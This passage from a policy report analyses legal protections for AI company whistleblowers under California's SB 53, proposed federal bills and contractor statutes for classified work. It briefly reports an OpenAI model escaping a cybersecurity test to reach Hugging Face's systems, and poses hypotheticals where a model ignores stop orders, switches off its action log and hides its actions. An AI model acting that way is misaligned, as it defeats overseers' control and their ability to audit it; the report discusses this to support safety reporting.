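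The class of protected employees may be wider than either side assumes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. On its broadest reading, anyone with some responsibility for information security would qualify, because a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property is a critical safety incident. The Labor Code definition supports this reading because it includes damage to or loss of property, whereas for the companies' own incident reports, SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The Act also instructs courts to interpret it liberally.

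A company could reply that the legislature replaced "employee" with "covered employee" for a reason, and that section 1107.1 refers to employees who are not covered. A court would therefore have to exclude some employees. The payment engineer seems likely to be excluded, while the security engineer has a good argument for being covered.

The notices that frontier developers must give about these rights may help employees tell whether they are covered. A company can display a notice in the workplace or send one to every covered employee each year and have her acknowledge it. An employee who has acknowledged such a notice has useful evidence that her employer considered her covered.

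### The first year

The first public figures will come from the state Attorney General, who must produce an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary need only include reports that were made under the new sections and that the office has reviewed. A product engineer's report of a violation under section 1102.5 might not appear in it, so a low number would be as hard to interpret as the ICIG's zero.

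No employee's report or lawsuit under the new sections had attracted wide attention by November 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used them, because the reports are confidential and a company may settle a dispute before it reaches court.

Ganz and Koch reported soon after the law passed that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They also cited a survey of employees at leading AI companies, run by Koch's organisation, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually distrustful. Still, one expert may be too few if the office has to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

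It is also unclear which companies the law binds. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably too short now, because companies have since trained bigger models. Google's revenue, for instance, is far above $500 million, so its status depends on how much computing it used to train its models. Outsiders often cannot check that figure, and employees may not know it either. Until her company confirms that it is a frontier developer, an employee can't be certain that section 1107.1 applies to her, although section 1102.5 protects her in any case.

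California may revise parts of the law. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "covered employee" is not among those it must review. On 18 November 2026, the state published broader recommendations for AI safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Wiener had said a year earlier that he had no plans to update SB 53.

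### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law protects more people with a simpler rule. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects those who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of victims, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Under that rule, the engineer and the tester could both report the danger facing 40 people and be protected.

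New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also invited people to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential online portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. From January 2027 she can enforce the RAISE Act, a state law that will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. An engineer in San Francisco could use the portal, but New York's employment law might not protect her.

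The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects the reporter's family members, which SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gap matters in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI and a company could pressure one through the other. The EU's AI Office has opened its own whistleblowing channel, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might use it if they cannot find an expert authority at home. But a European regulator is not among the recipients in section 1107.1, so a safety researcher in California who reported a danger only to the AI Office could lose the protection she would have had if she had called the state's hotline.

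## What would the proposed federal laws add?

SB 53 applies in one state and mainly protects people whose jobs involve safety. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would apply nationwide. The most detailed is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

### What an employee could report

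The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about two things. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights would fit this definition. An AI violation is either of these:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
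- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief is reasonable. It sets no minimum number of victims and has no list of weapons, so a danger to 40 people could qualify as well as a danger to 60. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

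Sayidali and colleagues discuss a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency. To be protected under SB 53, she would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the proposed AIWPA, she would need to reasonably believe that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

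That last condition could leave some employees unprotected, because the bill covers reports of a company's failure to respond to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. An engineer who tells her manager about a danger as soon as she discovers it has no failure to report yet. A court might well protect her anyway, because the bill covers information "regarding" a violation. But Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of dangers directly, as the 1989 Act does for federal employees.

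The AIWPA is also narrower than California law in that it covers only violations of federal law. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the bill should also cover companies that break their own safety protocols, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so employees there can already report some broken promises as violations of law.

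### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who "pays any compensation" to such a person for work. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a ten-person startup or a hospital that uses AI as well as to OpenAI.

Of the three people who read the chemical weapons test in the last section, the safety researcher and the payment engineer would now have the same protection. The tester's protection is still uncertain. The outside firm that pays her could not punish her for a report, but the developer may not count as her employer because it pays the firm rather than her. If the developer told the firm to take her off the project, she might have no claim against the developer.

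An employee could report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also tell her supervisor, or anyone else working for her employer who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. She would not need anyone's permission. The doubt about whether SB 53 protects reports to Congress would matter much less. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board, but it is less clear that a report to an outside director would count, since a director who is not an employee may not be "working for" the company.

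The bill would not protect disclosures to the press. It also would not require companies to run an anonymous reporting process, and it would give the officials who receive a report no new duty to keep the employee's name confidential.

### From the Labor Department to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill's procedure and burdens of proof come from a 2000 law that protects airline workers. Those burdens are essentially the same as SB 53's, so they favour the employee once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case.

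Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the AIWPA, she would have to show that her objections concerned a danger or violation that the bill covers. The timing would help her show that her objections contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence for its explanation.

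An employee who relies on the six-year period for bringing a claim described in The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) could lose her claim within the first year. Six years is only the outer limit for going to court. A second limit expires three years after the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts, and someone who has lost her job usually knows them quickly. She also has to go to the Labor Department first. The airline law allows only 90 days for that, and the bill sets no different deadline.

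An employee who wins would get:

- her job back, with the seniority she would have had;
- twice her lost pay, with interest;
- compensation for other losses, including her legal costs;
- any other remedy that the Secretary or the court thinks appropriate.

No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first, whereas SB 53 permits arbitration agreements. Unlike successful SEC whistleblowers, she would not receive a reward for the report itself.

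### Where the bill stands

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy, rather than to Grassley's Judiciary Committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in 2025 to support the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the companion bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

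In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill that contained nearly the same protections. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach proposals that might never get a vote on their own. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

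*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to the defence bill, particularly on chip exports to China. No published account appears to establish whether they were still considering the whistleblower amendment.

Grassley also tried to pass the AIWPA by unanimous consent in late September, according to The Legal 500. A single senator can block this shortcut, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November. The Legal 500's article, which seems to be the only public account of the attempt, does not name an objector. Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different AI bill this way on 16 September, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*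 (2026) reported, but that is not evidence that he objected to Grassley's.

If the AIWPA does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. The bill has senior sponsors in both parties, so the change in control probably hurts it less than it would hurt most Republican bills.

### The Great American AI Act

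Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a much broader law on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors for lawfully reporting "a violation of federal AI law", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Its remedies match the AIWPA's, including double back pay.

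The summary does not mention dangers that break no law. The draft would create new federal duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, so employees would have more kinds of violations to report than they do now. But an employee worried about a danger that the framework does not cover might have no protection.

This matters more because, for three years after enactment, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as laws the draft would "federalize", or replace with national standards. State attorneys general could enforce the new standards. General labour and workplace laws would remain in force, including California's section 1102.5 and New York's whistleblower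 law.

SB 53's whistleblower sections are in California's Labor Code, but they apply only to frontier developers, so they look more like AI law than general labour law. If the federal draft overrides them, a safety researcher in San Francisco could lose protection she has today. In the chemical weapons example, if the company has broken no law, only SB 53 protects her report, and according to the official summary, the draft would not replace that protection. New York employees would lose less, because their general law already protects reports of dangers.

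### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, covers all nine sections of the bill, and none of them protects whistleblowers.

Its override of state law is also narrower. States could not set their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Whistleblower rules are not on that list, so the San Francisco researcher could probably still rely on SB 53 when she reports a danger. But SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53's own disclosure and incident-reporting rules, which the bill would override. She would have to report a violation of the federal rules that replace them, probably under section 1102.5, which covers violations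 of both federal and state law.

The bill's override of state laws may narrow further. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had given lawmakers its own draft bill. The company's statement, included in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, covers testing, independent evaluators and the government's power to block dangerous models, but not whistleblowers.

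Little is publicly known about the whistleblower terms in Anthropic's draft bill beyond their existence. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists protecting whistleblowers among the duties of covered developers, but does not explain which reports the draft would protect, who could receive them or what remedies employees would have. Only the largest developers would have these duties, so staff at smaller companies would probably gain no protection. The firm also reports that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That list resembles the FRONTIER Act's, and it leaves unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower sections would survive.

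| Proposal | Reports it would protect | Effect on SB 53's whistleblower sections | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWPA | Security lapses, federal violations and failures to respond to dangers | None | In committee; fate of the defence bill amendment unclear |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law, according to the official summary | Probably overrides them for three years | Discussion draft |
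| FRONTIER Act | None | Leaves reports of dangers alone, but displaces many of the rules whose breach employees can report | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Not public | Not public | Privately shared with lawmakers |

### Three possible gaps

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but argue that the bills leave three gaps. They consider the AIWPA the strongest of the proposals, so its text is a good test of their argument.

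They argue first that a company could keep asking employees to sign agreements that silence them. The text of the AIWPA supports this. A contract could not take away an employee's rights under the act, but the company would face no penalty for writing one that claimed to. The ban on threats does not help, because it covers only threats made in response to a report, and employees usually sign such agreements before they have reported anything.

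Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes imposing a silencing agreement a violation in itself. This would help, but the SEC was still bringing cases in 2024, more than a decade after adopting the rule, so companies were evidently willing to risk breaking it. The rule also depends on the SEC's enforcement staff, so Congress would have to give some agency the same job for AI companies and set a penalty large enough to deter them.

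The second gap is that the AIWPA would not normally cover outside testers who receive no pay. AI companies rely on academics and volunteers to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, and can cut off the access of anyone who finds something embarrassing. Someone who tests a model in return for free use of it might argue that this is compensation, but she would still have to persuade a court that she was a contractor. Some paid testers may also be unprotected, as the example of the contracted tester shows.

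A remedy for outside researchers is harder to write than one for employees. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company can fairly cut off someone who breaks its terms of service. A law would therefore have to distinguish punishing a researcher for a report from excluding one for misusing the model, and the same researcher may have done both.

Their third concern is equity. The bill does not mention it, and they think a court might not treat cancelling an employee's shares as retaliation. But the bill seems to give more protection than they suggest. It prohibits a company from discriminating "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or "post-employment", which should cover cancelling a former employee's shares or keeping her out of a share sale because she reported a danger.

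The remedy is less certain because it depends on whether back pay includes equity. Suppose a researcher who earns $300,000 a year in salary and $250,000 in equity is out of work for 18 months. If back pay means only salary, she has lost $450,000 and would receive twice that, $900,000. If it includes equity, she has lost $825,000 and would receive $1.65 million. Shares she had earned before she was fired are not back pay on either reading. She would have to claim them as ordinary damages, which are not doubled, and prove the value of shares that have no public market.

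Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. It would be worth adding, but it would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case they use to introduce the problem. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign an agreement. The AIWPA protects only people who provide information, but a ban on the agreements themselves would have protected him.

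### The case against wider protection

The AIWPA gives companies reason to worry about their trade secrets. An intelligence employee takes secrets to two congressional committees with cleared staff and secure rooms. Under the bill, an engineer could send a company's training methods to any member of Congress, and the member would not be required to keep them confidential. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so the company could not sue a senator who read the methods out in the chamber.

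The bill limits this risk by protecting only a "lawful act", but that phrase could leave honest employees unprotected. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may fall outside the immunity. Her company could then argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the AIWPA does not protect her. Congress could address both problems by extending the immunity to reports under the AIWPA and requiring employees to make them in confidence.

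Another objection is that wide protection encourages weak claims. An employee who expects to lose her job could prepare a case for the Labor Department by emailing her manager a vague warning about safety. The company would probably win if her belief was unreasonable, but it would have to pay for its defence, and the risk of owing double back pay gives it a reason to settle. The AIWPA makes this problem worse because it covers any federal violation related to the use of AI, so an ordinary dispute about a bank's lending software could become an AI whistleblower case. Congress could narrow that part of the definition without removing protection from anyone who reports a serious danger.

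Some disagreements about policy will also look like reports of danger. Suppose a test shows that a model helps beginners with one step in making a toxin, and the company adds a filter that stops 95 percent of such requests. One engineer thinks this is appropriate and another thinks it is reckless. The 1998 intelligence law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, but the AIWPA does not.

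This objection is weaker than it looks, because protecting the second engineer's report does not require anyone to agree with her. The company can still release the model, and the agency can read her report and decide that the filter is good enough. An exclusion would also be easy to abuse, since managers could describe almost any warning as a disagreement about acceptable risk. But this reply holds only if someone at the agency can tell a good filter from a bad one.

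### Who would investigate the danger?

The AIWPA does not create an office to receive employees' reports or require any existing office to act on them, so the Attorney General could ignore the engineer's warning about her company's model. The Labor Department would investigate whether the company had punished her, not whether the model was dangerous.

The Great American AI Act would do more to build expertise. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current budget of $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. But the official summary mentions no duty for CAISI to investigate what employees report. If Congress passed only the AIWPA, it might be unclear whether the law protected reports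 to CAISI, because CAISI writes voluntary standards and may not count as a regulatory agency.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to supplying an investigator. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and let members of the public, presumably including employees, report critical safety incidents to that office confidentially. The Under Secretary "shall" review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. The public channel covers only incidents, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and only large developers can use the separate channel for catastrophic risks. An employee who saw a danger before it caused an incident could therefore use neither channel.

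The word "may" makes sense because anyone could send in a report, and an office that had to review them all might spend its time on chatbot complaints. Congress could solve this by requiring a review only when the report comes from someone who works or has worked on the model. It could also have the office accept reports of dangers as well as incidents.

Anthropic's draft would also send developers' incident reports to the Commerce Department and require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. It is not publicly known whether anyone would have to look into an employee's report.

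If Congress passed both the AIWPA and the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an engineer could take her evidence to an official with technical staff, and her company could not lawfully fire her for it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is more power than any inspector general has over an intelligence programme, but nobody in the department would have to read her report.

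## What can an AI employee report about classified work?

Some employees of AI companies have security clearances and work on classified government systems. For example, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) promises cleared engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". A cleared engineer must protect both her company's secrets and the government's. Employment law may protect her when she reports a danger, but she can still commit a crime if she reveals classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it.

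An AI employee's rights depend largely on which agency is buying the work. An engineer on an ordinary defence contract can eventually sue over reprisal, but one on an NSA contract cannot. This difference matters to OpenAI's staff because the company's agreement does not let intelligence agencies such as the NSA use its models without a separate contract (CDO Magazine, 2026).

### Which law covers which contract

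According to the Congressional Research Service, contractors as well as agency staff can use the ICWPA's route to Congress. An AI company's engineer working on an NSA contract can therefore use it to report an urgent concern.

Section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, protects her from reprisal. It covers employees of contractors and subcontractors that work for six named agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, or for other intelligence units the President has designated. They may report a violation of federal law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

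The ban on reprisal applies to managers at the agency and at any of its contractors, which could help an engineer whose company works with others on a project. John Reidy lost his job at the CIA contractor ManTech, but emptywheel's *Is the Intelligence Community Inspector General Trying to Give Contractors Whistleblower Protections?* (2015) notes that another contractor, Raytheon, was involved in some of the alleged retaliation.

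The weakness of section 3234 is its enforcement, which Congress left to the President. An agency head can reinstate an agency employee, but the section does not specify how to make a private company reinstate one of its own.

Section 4701 of Title 10 in the U.S. Code gives employees of defence contractors a much stronger remedy, which they cannot sign away. An engineer has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the company disobeys, the agency head must take it to court. If he rejects her claim, or has not ruled within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. The company has to meet the same "clear and convincing" standard as most federal agencies.

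Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, covers contractors of most other federal agencies.

| Buyer of the work | Statute on reprisal | Who can order a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA, the NSA or another covered intelligence agency | Title 50, section 3234 | The executive branch only |
| The Defense Department or NASA, for other work | Title 10, section 4701 | The agency head, then a federal court |
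| Most other agencies, for other work | Title 41, section 4712 | The agency head, then a federal court |

The defence and civilian statutes both exclude intelligence work. They don't protect an employee of an intelligence contractor if her disclosure relates to an intelligence organisation's activity, or if she discovered the information while working for one. The civilian statute's exclusion appears in the federal purchasing rules under *Scope of subpart*.

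The company's other contracts can therefore change an engineer's rights. Suppose she works on an Army logistics system and learns of a fault in a model that the NSA uses. If her company also has an NSA contract, the defence statute does not protect her report about the NSA's model, and she has to rely on section 3234. If the company has no intelligence contract, the defence statute might protect the same report. She may not know whether the company has an intelligence contract, since its existence can be secret.

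Some engineers may have no protection under any of the three statutes. The general contractor laws exclude all 18 intelligence organisations, and section 3234 does not cover the FBI or any smaller intelligence unit that the President has not designated. An engineer whose company works for the State Department's intelligence bureau could be unprotected.

The defence statute also may not cover every kind of agreement. It applies to a "contract awarded by the head of an agency", but the Pentagon often buys experimental technology through agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from many procurement rules.

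### Why the AI laws may not help

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as FindLaw reproduces it, excludes any risk from "Lawful activity of the federal government". An engineer who believes a lawful military use of her company's model could kill hundreds of people cannot rely on SB 53's danger provision to report it. The exclusion does not apply to unlawful uses, but whether a use is lawful may depend on a secret legal opinion she has never seen.

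The harder case is a lawful use in which the model malfunctions. Suppose a military command uses a model to plan supply routes and the model starts ignoring instructions to stop. The company could argue that the risk comes from federal activity because it exists only where the command uses the model. The engineer could reply that the command's lawful activity is planning routes, while the danger comes from the model evading control. Her reading seems better because SB 53 lists evading the control of a "user" among the dangers it covers, but no court appears to have decided the question.

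Even if she is right, she still needs to find someone who can lawfully hear the secret. The staff who answer the California Attorney General's hotline are unlikely to have clearance for a Pentagon programme, and her own supervisor may not have it either. A federal inspector general is probably a "federal authority" under SB 53, so the state law might let her sue if she is punished for a report that she could already lawfully make.

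The AIWPA, as introduced in the US Senate, does not exclude intelligence work. But it protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information. An engineer who gave classified information to a member of Congress not authorised to receive it might therefore lose the bill's protection.

The AIWPA could still help an engineer who disclosed the secret to someone allowed to hear it, such as a cleared supervisor or one of the intelligence committees. If her company punished her, she could take a retaliation claim to federal court, which section 3234 does not let her do.

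### The same fault in two deployments

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance investigates safety failures at a large AI company in San Francisco. While testing a commercial product that helps run chemical plants, she finds that the model sometimes ignores an order to stop and switches off the log of its actions. She reasonably estimates that one such failure could kill more than 50 people. A month later, on a classified network, she sees the same behaviour in a version that the Army uses to route ammunition convoys.

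She can report the commercial danger under SB 53 as if she had no clearance, but she must leave out everything she learned from the classified system. She cannot write that she has seen the fault twice, even though its recurrence is her best evidence that the first instance was not a fluke. If the Army's use of the model is secret, she cannot mention that either.

A company's own test results do not ordinarily become classified because an agency uses the same model. But suppose an employee reports a weakness she found in a commercial test, and the Army uses that model in a convoy system. The Army might claim that the weakness in its system is classified because an enemy could exploit it, and her report would reveal that weakness to anyone who knew which model the Army had bought. If she has also seen classified logs from the convoy system, a dated record of the commercial test, made before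 she saw them, would help her show where her information came from.

She would have a harder time if she had found the fault on the classified network first. Just asking an uncleared colleague to test the commercial product for that exact behaviour could reveal what she had seen. She would probably need the Army to approve an unclassified description of the fault before the company could look for it in the chemical plants, so secrecy about one deployment could delay the repair of another.

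The table gives the safest recipients for each report, and adds a version of the example in which the classified customer is the NSA.

| Report | Who may receive it | What she must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | The Attorney General, a federal authority, her supervisor, a covered colleague who can investigate, or the company's anonymous process | Everything from the classified system, including the fact that the fault appeared there |
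| Army convoy system | The Defense Department's inspector general, officials who oversee the contract, or a company employee responsible for dealing with misconduct, if cleared for the programme | Any secret that the recipient is not cleared for or does not need |
| NSA system | The NSA's, Defense Department's or intelligence community's inspector general, the DNI, a responsible NSA official or cleared company supervisor, or the intelligence committees through the ICWPA procedure | The same, and anything that the security guidance tells her to withhold from the committees |

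The hotlines that ODNI publishes for the inspectors general appear to be ordinary telephone numbers, so an AI employee should call one only to arrange a secure way to hand over the classified details.

The defence statute lists more recipients than the table does. Its list includes any member of Congress, GAO, law enforcement officials, and a court or grand jury. But a law that protects an employee's job when she speaks to someone does not necessarily permit her to give that person classified information. The purchasing rules state, under *Classified information*, that section 4712, the civilian statute, creates no new right to disclose classified material.

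The defence statute has no equivalent sentence. Unlike section 3234, it also does not require a disclosure to be "lawful". An engineer could therefore argue that her company may not fire her for telling a senator about the convoys, even if he was not authorised to know about them. That reading is defensible, but it would not stop the government from prosecuting her or withdrawing her clearance, so she would be unwise to rely on it.

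An employee who tells a cleared colleague on the safety team may also lack protection. Under the defence statute, the colleague is a proper recipient if his job includes investigating or addressing misconduct. Within the company, Section 3234 lists only supervisors and the head of the company as people she can tell. In the NSA version, a conversation with a cleared safety researcher who supervises nobody might therefore be legal but not a protected disclosure.

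She also has to connect the fault to something the law covers. A danger to soldiers in a convoy may not be a danger to "public health or safety", and a faulty model is not by itself "gross mismanagement" of a contract. Her case would be stronger if she had warned the contract officials and they had kept using the model without checking it. The NSA version of her case is easier to make, because Congress removed the word "gross" from section 3234's mismanagement standard in 2022. A model that hides its actions during an intelligence operation could also be a "serious or flagrant problem", which would make it an urgent concern.

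### When the agency orders the punishment

A company generally cannot excuse reprisal by saying that the agency asked for it. But all three contractor statutes make an exception when an official with the proper authority issues a "nondiscretionary directive", an order that leaves the company no choice. If an Army official with that authority orders the company to take the engineer off the convoy system, the company can obey without breaking the defence statute.

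Suppose the company then fires her and bars her from selling her shares, neither of which the Army ordered. The exception's wording favours the engineer, because it excuses only what the official directed. The company's best defence would be that it dismissed her because the order left her with no work, not because of her report. That might persuade a jury if the company did only classified work. An AI company with a large commercial business could usually find her another job, and it would struggle to explain why losing access to an Army network should stop her from selling her shares.

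No court appears to have settled how far the exception goes, and there is little case law on related questions. FEDweek describes a contractor's complaint under the 2013 law that extended these protections. An inspector general found no precedent on the law's scope and concluded that it covers only retaliation by a person's own employer, even if a federal official asked for the retaliation, and gives contractors no right to sue the government.

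If that is right, an engineer may have nobody to sue when an official orders her removal out of spite. The company is excused because it obeyed, and the government is not her employer. The Pentagon can consider disciplining the official, but that would not give her back her work. Section 3234 forbids agency officials to direct a reprisal against a contractor's employee, but she would again depend on the executive branch to enforce it. If the agency withdraws her clearance instead, she has only the limited appeals that other intelligence employees have.

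### What S. 874 would change

The Senate passed a bill that would close part of this gap on 29 April 2026. Senator Gary Peters, who introduced S. 874 with Senator Grassley, told colleagues that loopholes had let officials retaliate against whistleblowers "with absolutely no accountability". The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would amend both the defence and civilian statutes to:

- remove the exceptions for intelligence work;
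- deny officials any authority to request a reprisal, and let agencies propose discipline for those who do;
- protect employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law related to the contract;
- stop companies from using arbitration agreements to keep these cases out of court.

The engineer on the NSA contract would gain most, because she could use the defence statute and eventually sue her company. S. 874 does not amend section 3234, which would keep its exception for agency orders, so she would have good reason to bring her claim under the defence statute instead.

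The bill would also create a new uncertainty about classified information. By removing the intelligence exceptions, it would extend the defence statute's protection to an NSA contractor's reports to any member of Congress, but that statute would still have no provision on classified information. The civilian statute, which would cover CIA contractors, would still give no right to disclose it. Congress could avoid this difference by adding the same rule to the defence statute and naming cleared recipients in both.

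S. 874 also seems to contain a drafting mistake that would remove a protection for whistleblowers. The bill would replace paragraph (7) of the defence statute's rules on remedies with a stronger ban on waiving rights. That paragraph used to contain the existing ban, but Congress renumbered the paragraphs in December 2024, and paragraph (7) now sets the burden of proof. As passed, the bill would delete the rule that makes a defence contractor justify a dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, and would leave the old ban on waivers in place alongside the new one. The House could correct this, but the Senate would then have to approve the bill again.

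Representatives Robert Garcia and James Comer introduced the companion bill, U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). Peters said the House oversight committee had approved it unanimously. FastDemocracy's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* records that the House received the Senate's version on 4 May 2026 and held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee. The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* gives the same status, and no later action appears to have been reported. Like the AIWPA, the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

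## Which parts of the intelligence model would work for AI employees?

Most AI employees never do classified work, so lawmakers designing a channel for them can choose which parts of the intelligence model to copy. The table compares SB 53 and the AIWPA, as introduced in the US Senate, with the ICWPA and the reprisal rules Congress later added to it.

| Question | ICWPA | SB 53 | AIWPA |
|---|---|---|---|
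| Who may report? | Current and former staff and contractors of intelligence agencies | Employees of frontier developers whose jobs involve safety risks; other employees may report violations of law under section 1102.5 | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What threshold applies? | An urgent concern, chiefly a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, of a listed kind; or a violation of SB 53 | A security lapse, a federal violation, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
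| Who receives the report? | An inspector general, then the agency head or DNI, then the intelligence committees | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can act |
| What deadlines bind the recipient? | 14 days to judge credibility and 7 to forward; none for security guidance | None for the state; large developers must send monthly updates on internal reports | None |
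| Can the accused delay it? | Yes, if the accused is the official who must deliver it or give guidance | An internal report, possibly; a report to the state, no | An internal report, possibly; an outside report, no |
| Who hears a reprisal claim? | The agency's own inspector general, then sometimes a panel of three others | A court, or possibly an arbitrator | The Labor Department, then a federal court if there is no decision in 180 days |
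| Is public disclosure ever protected? | No | No | No |

Only the ICWPA puts outside recipients on a timetable. Only the two AI laws let an employee take a reprisal claim to a court.

### An engineer who foresees the Hugging Face attack

Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test. The answer depends on details they leave open, so the engineer in this example and everything she sees are hypothetical.

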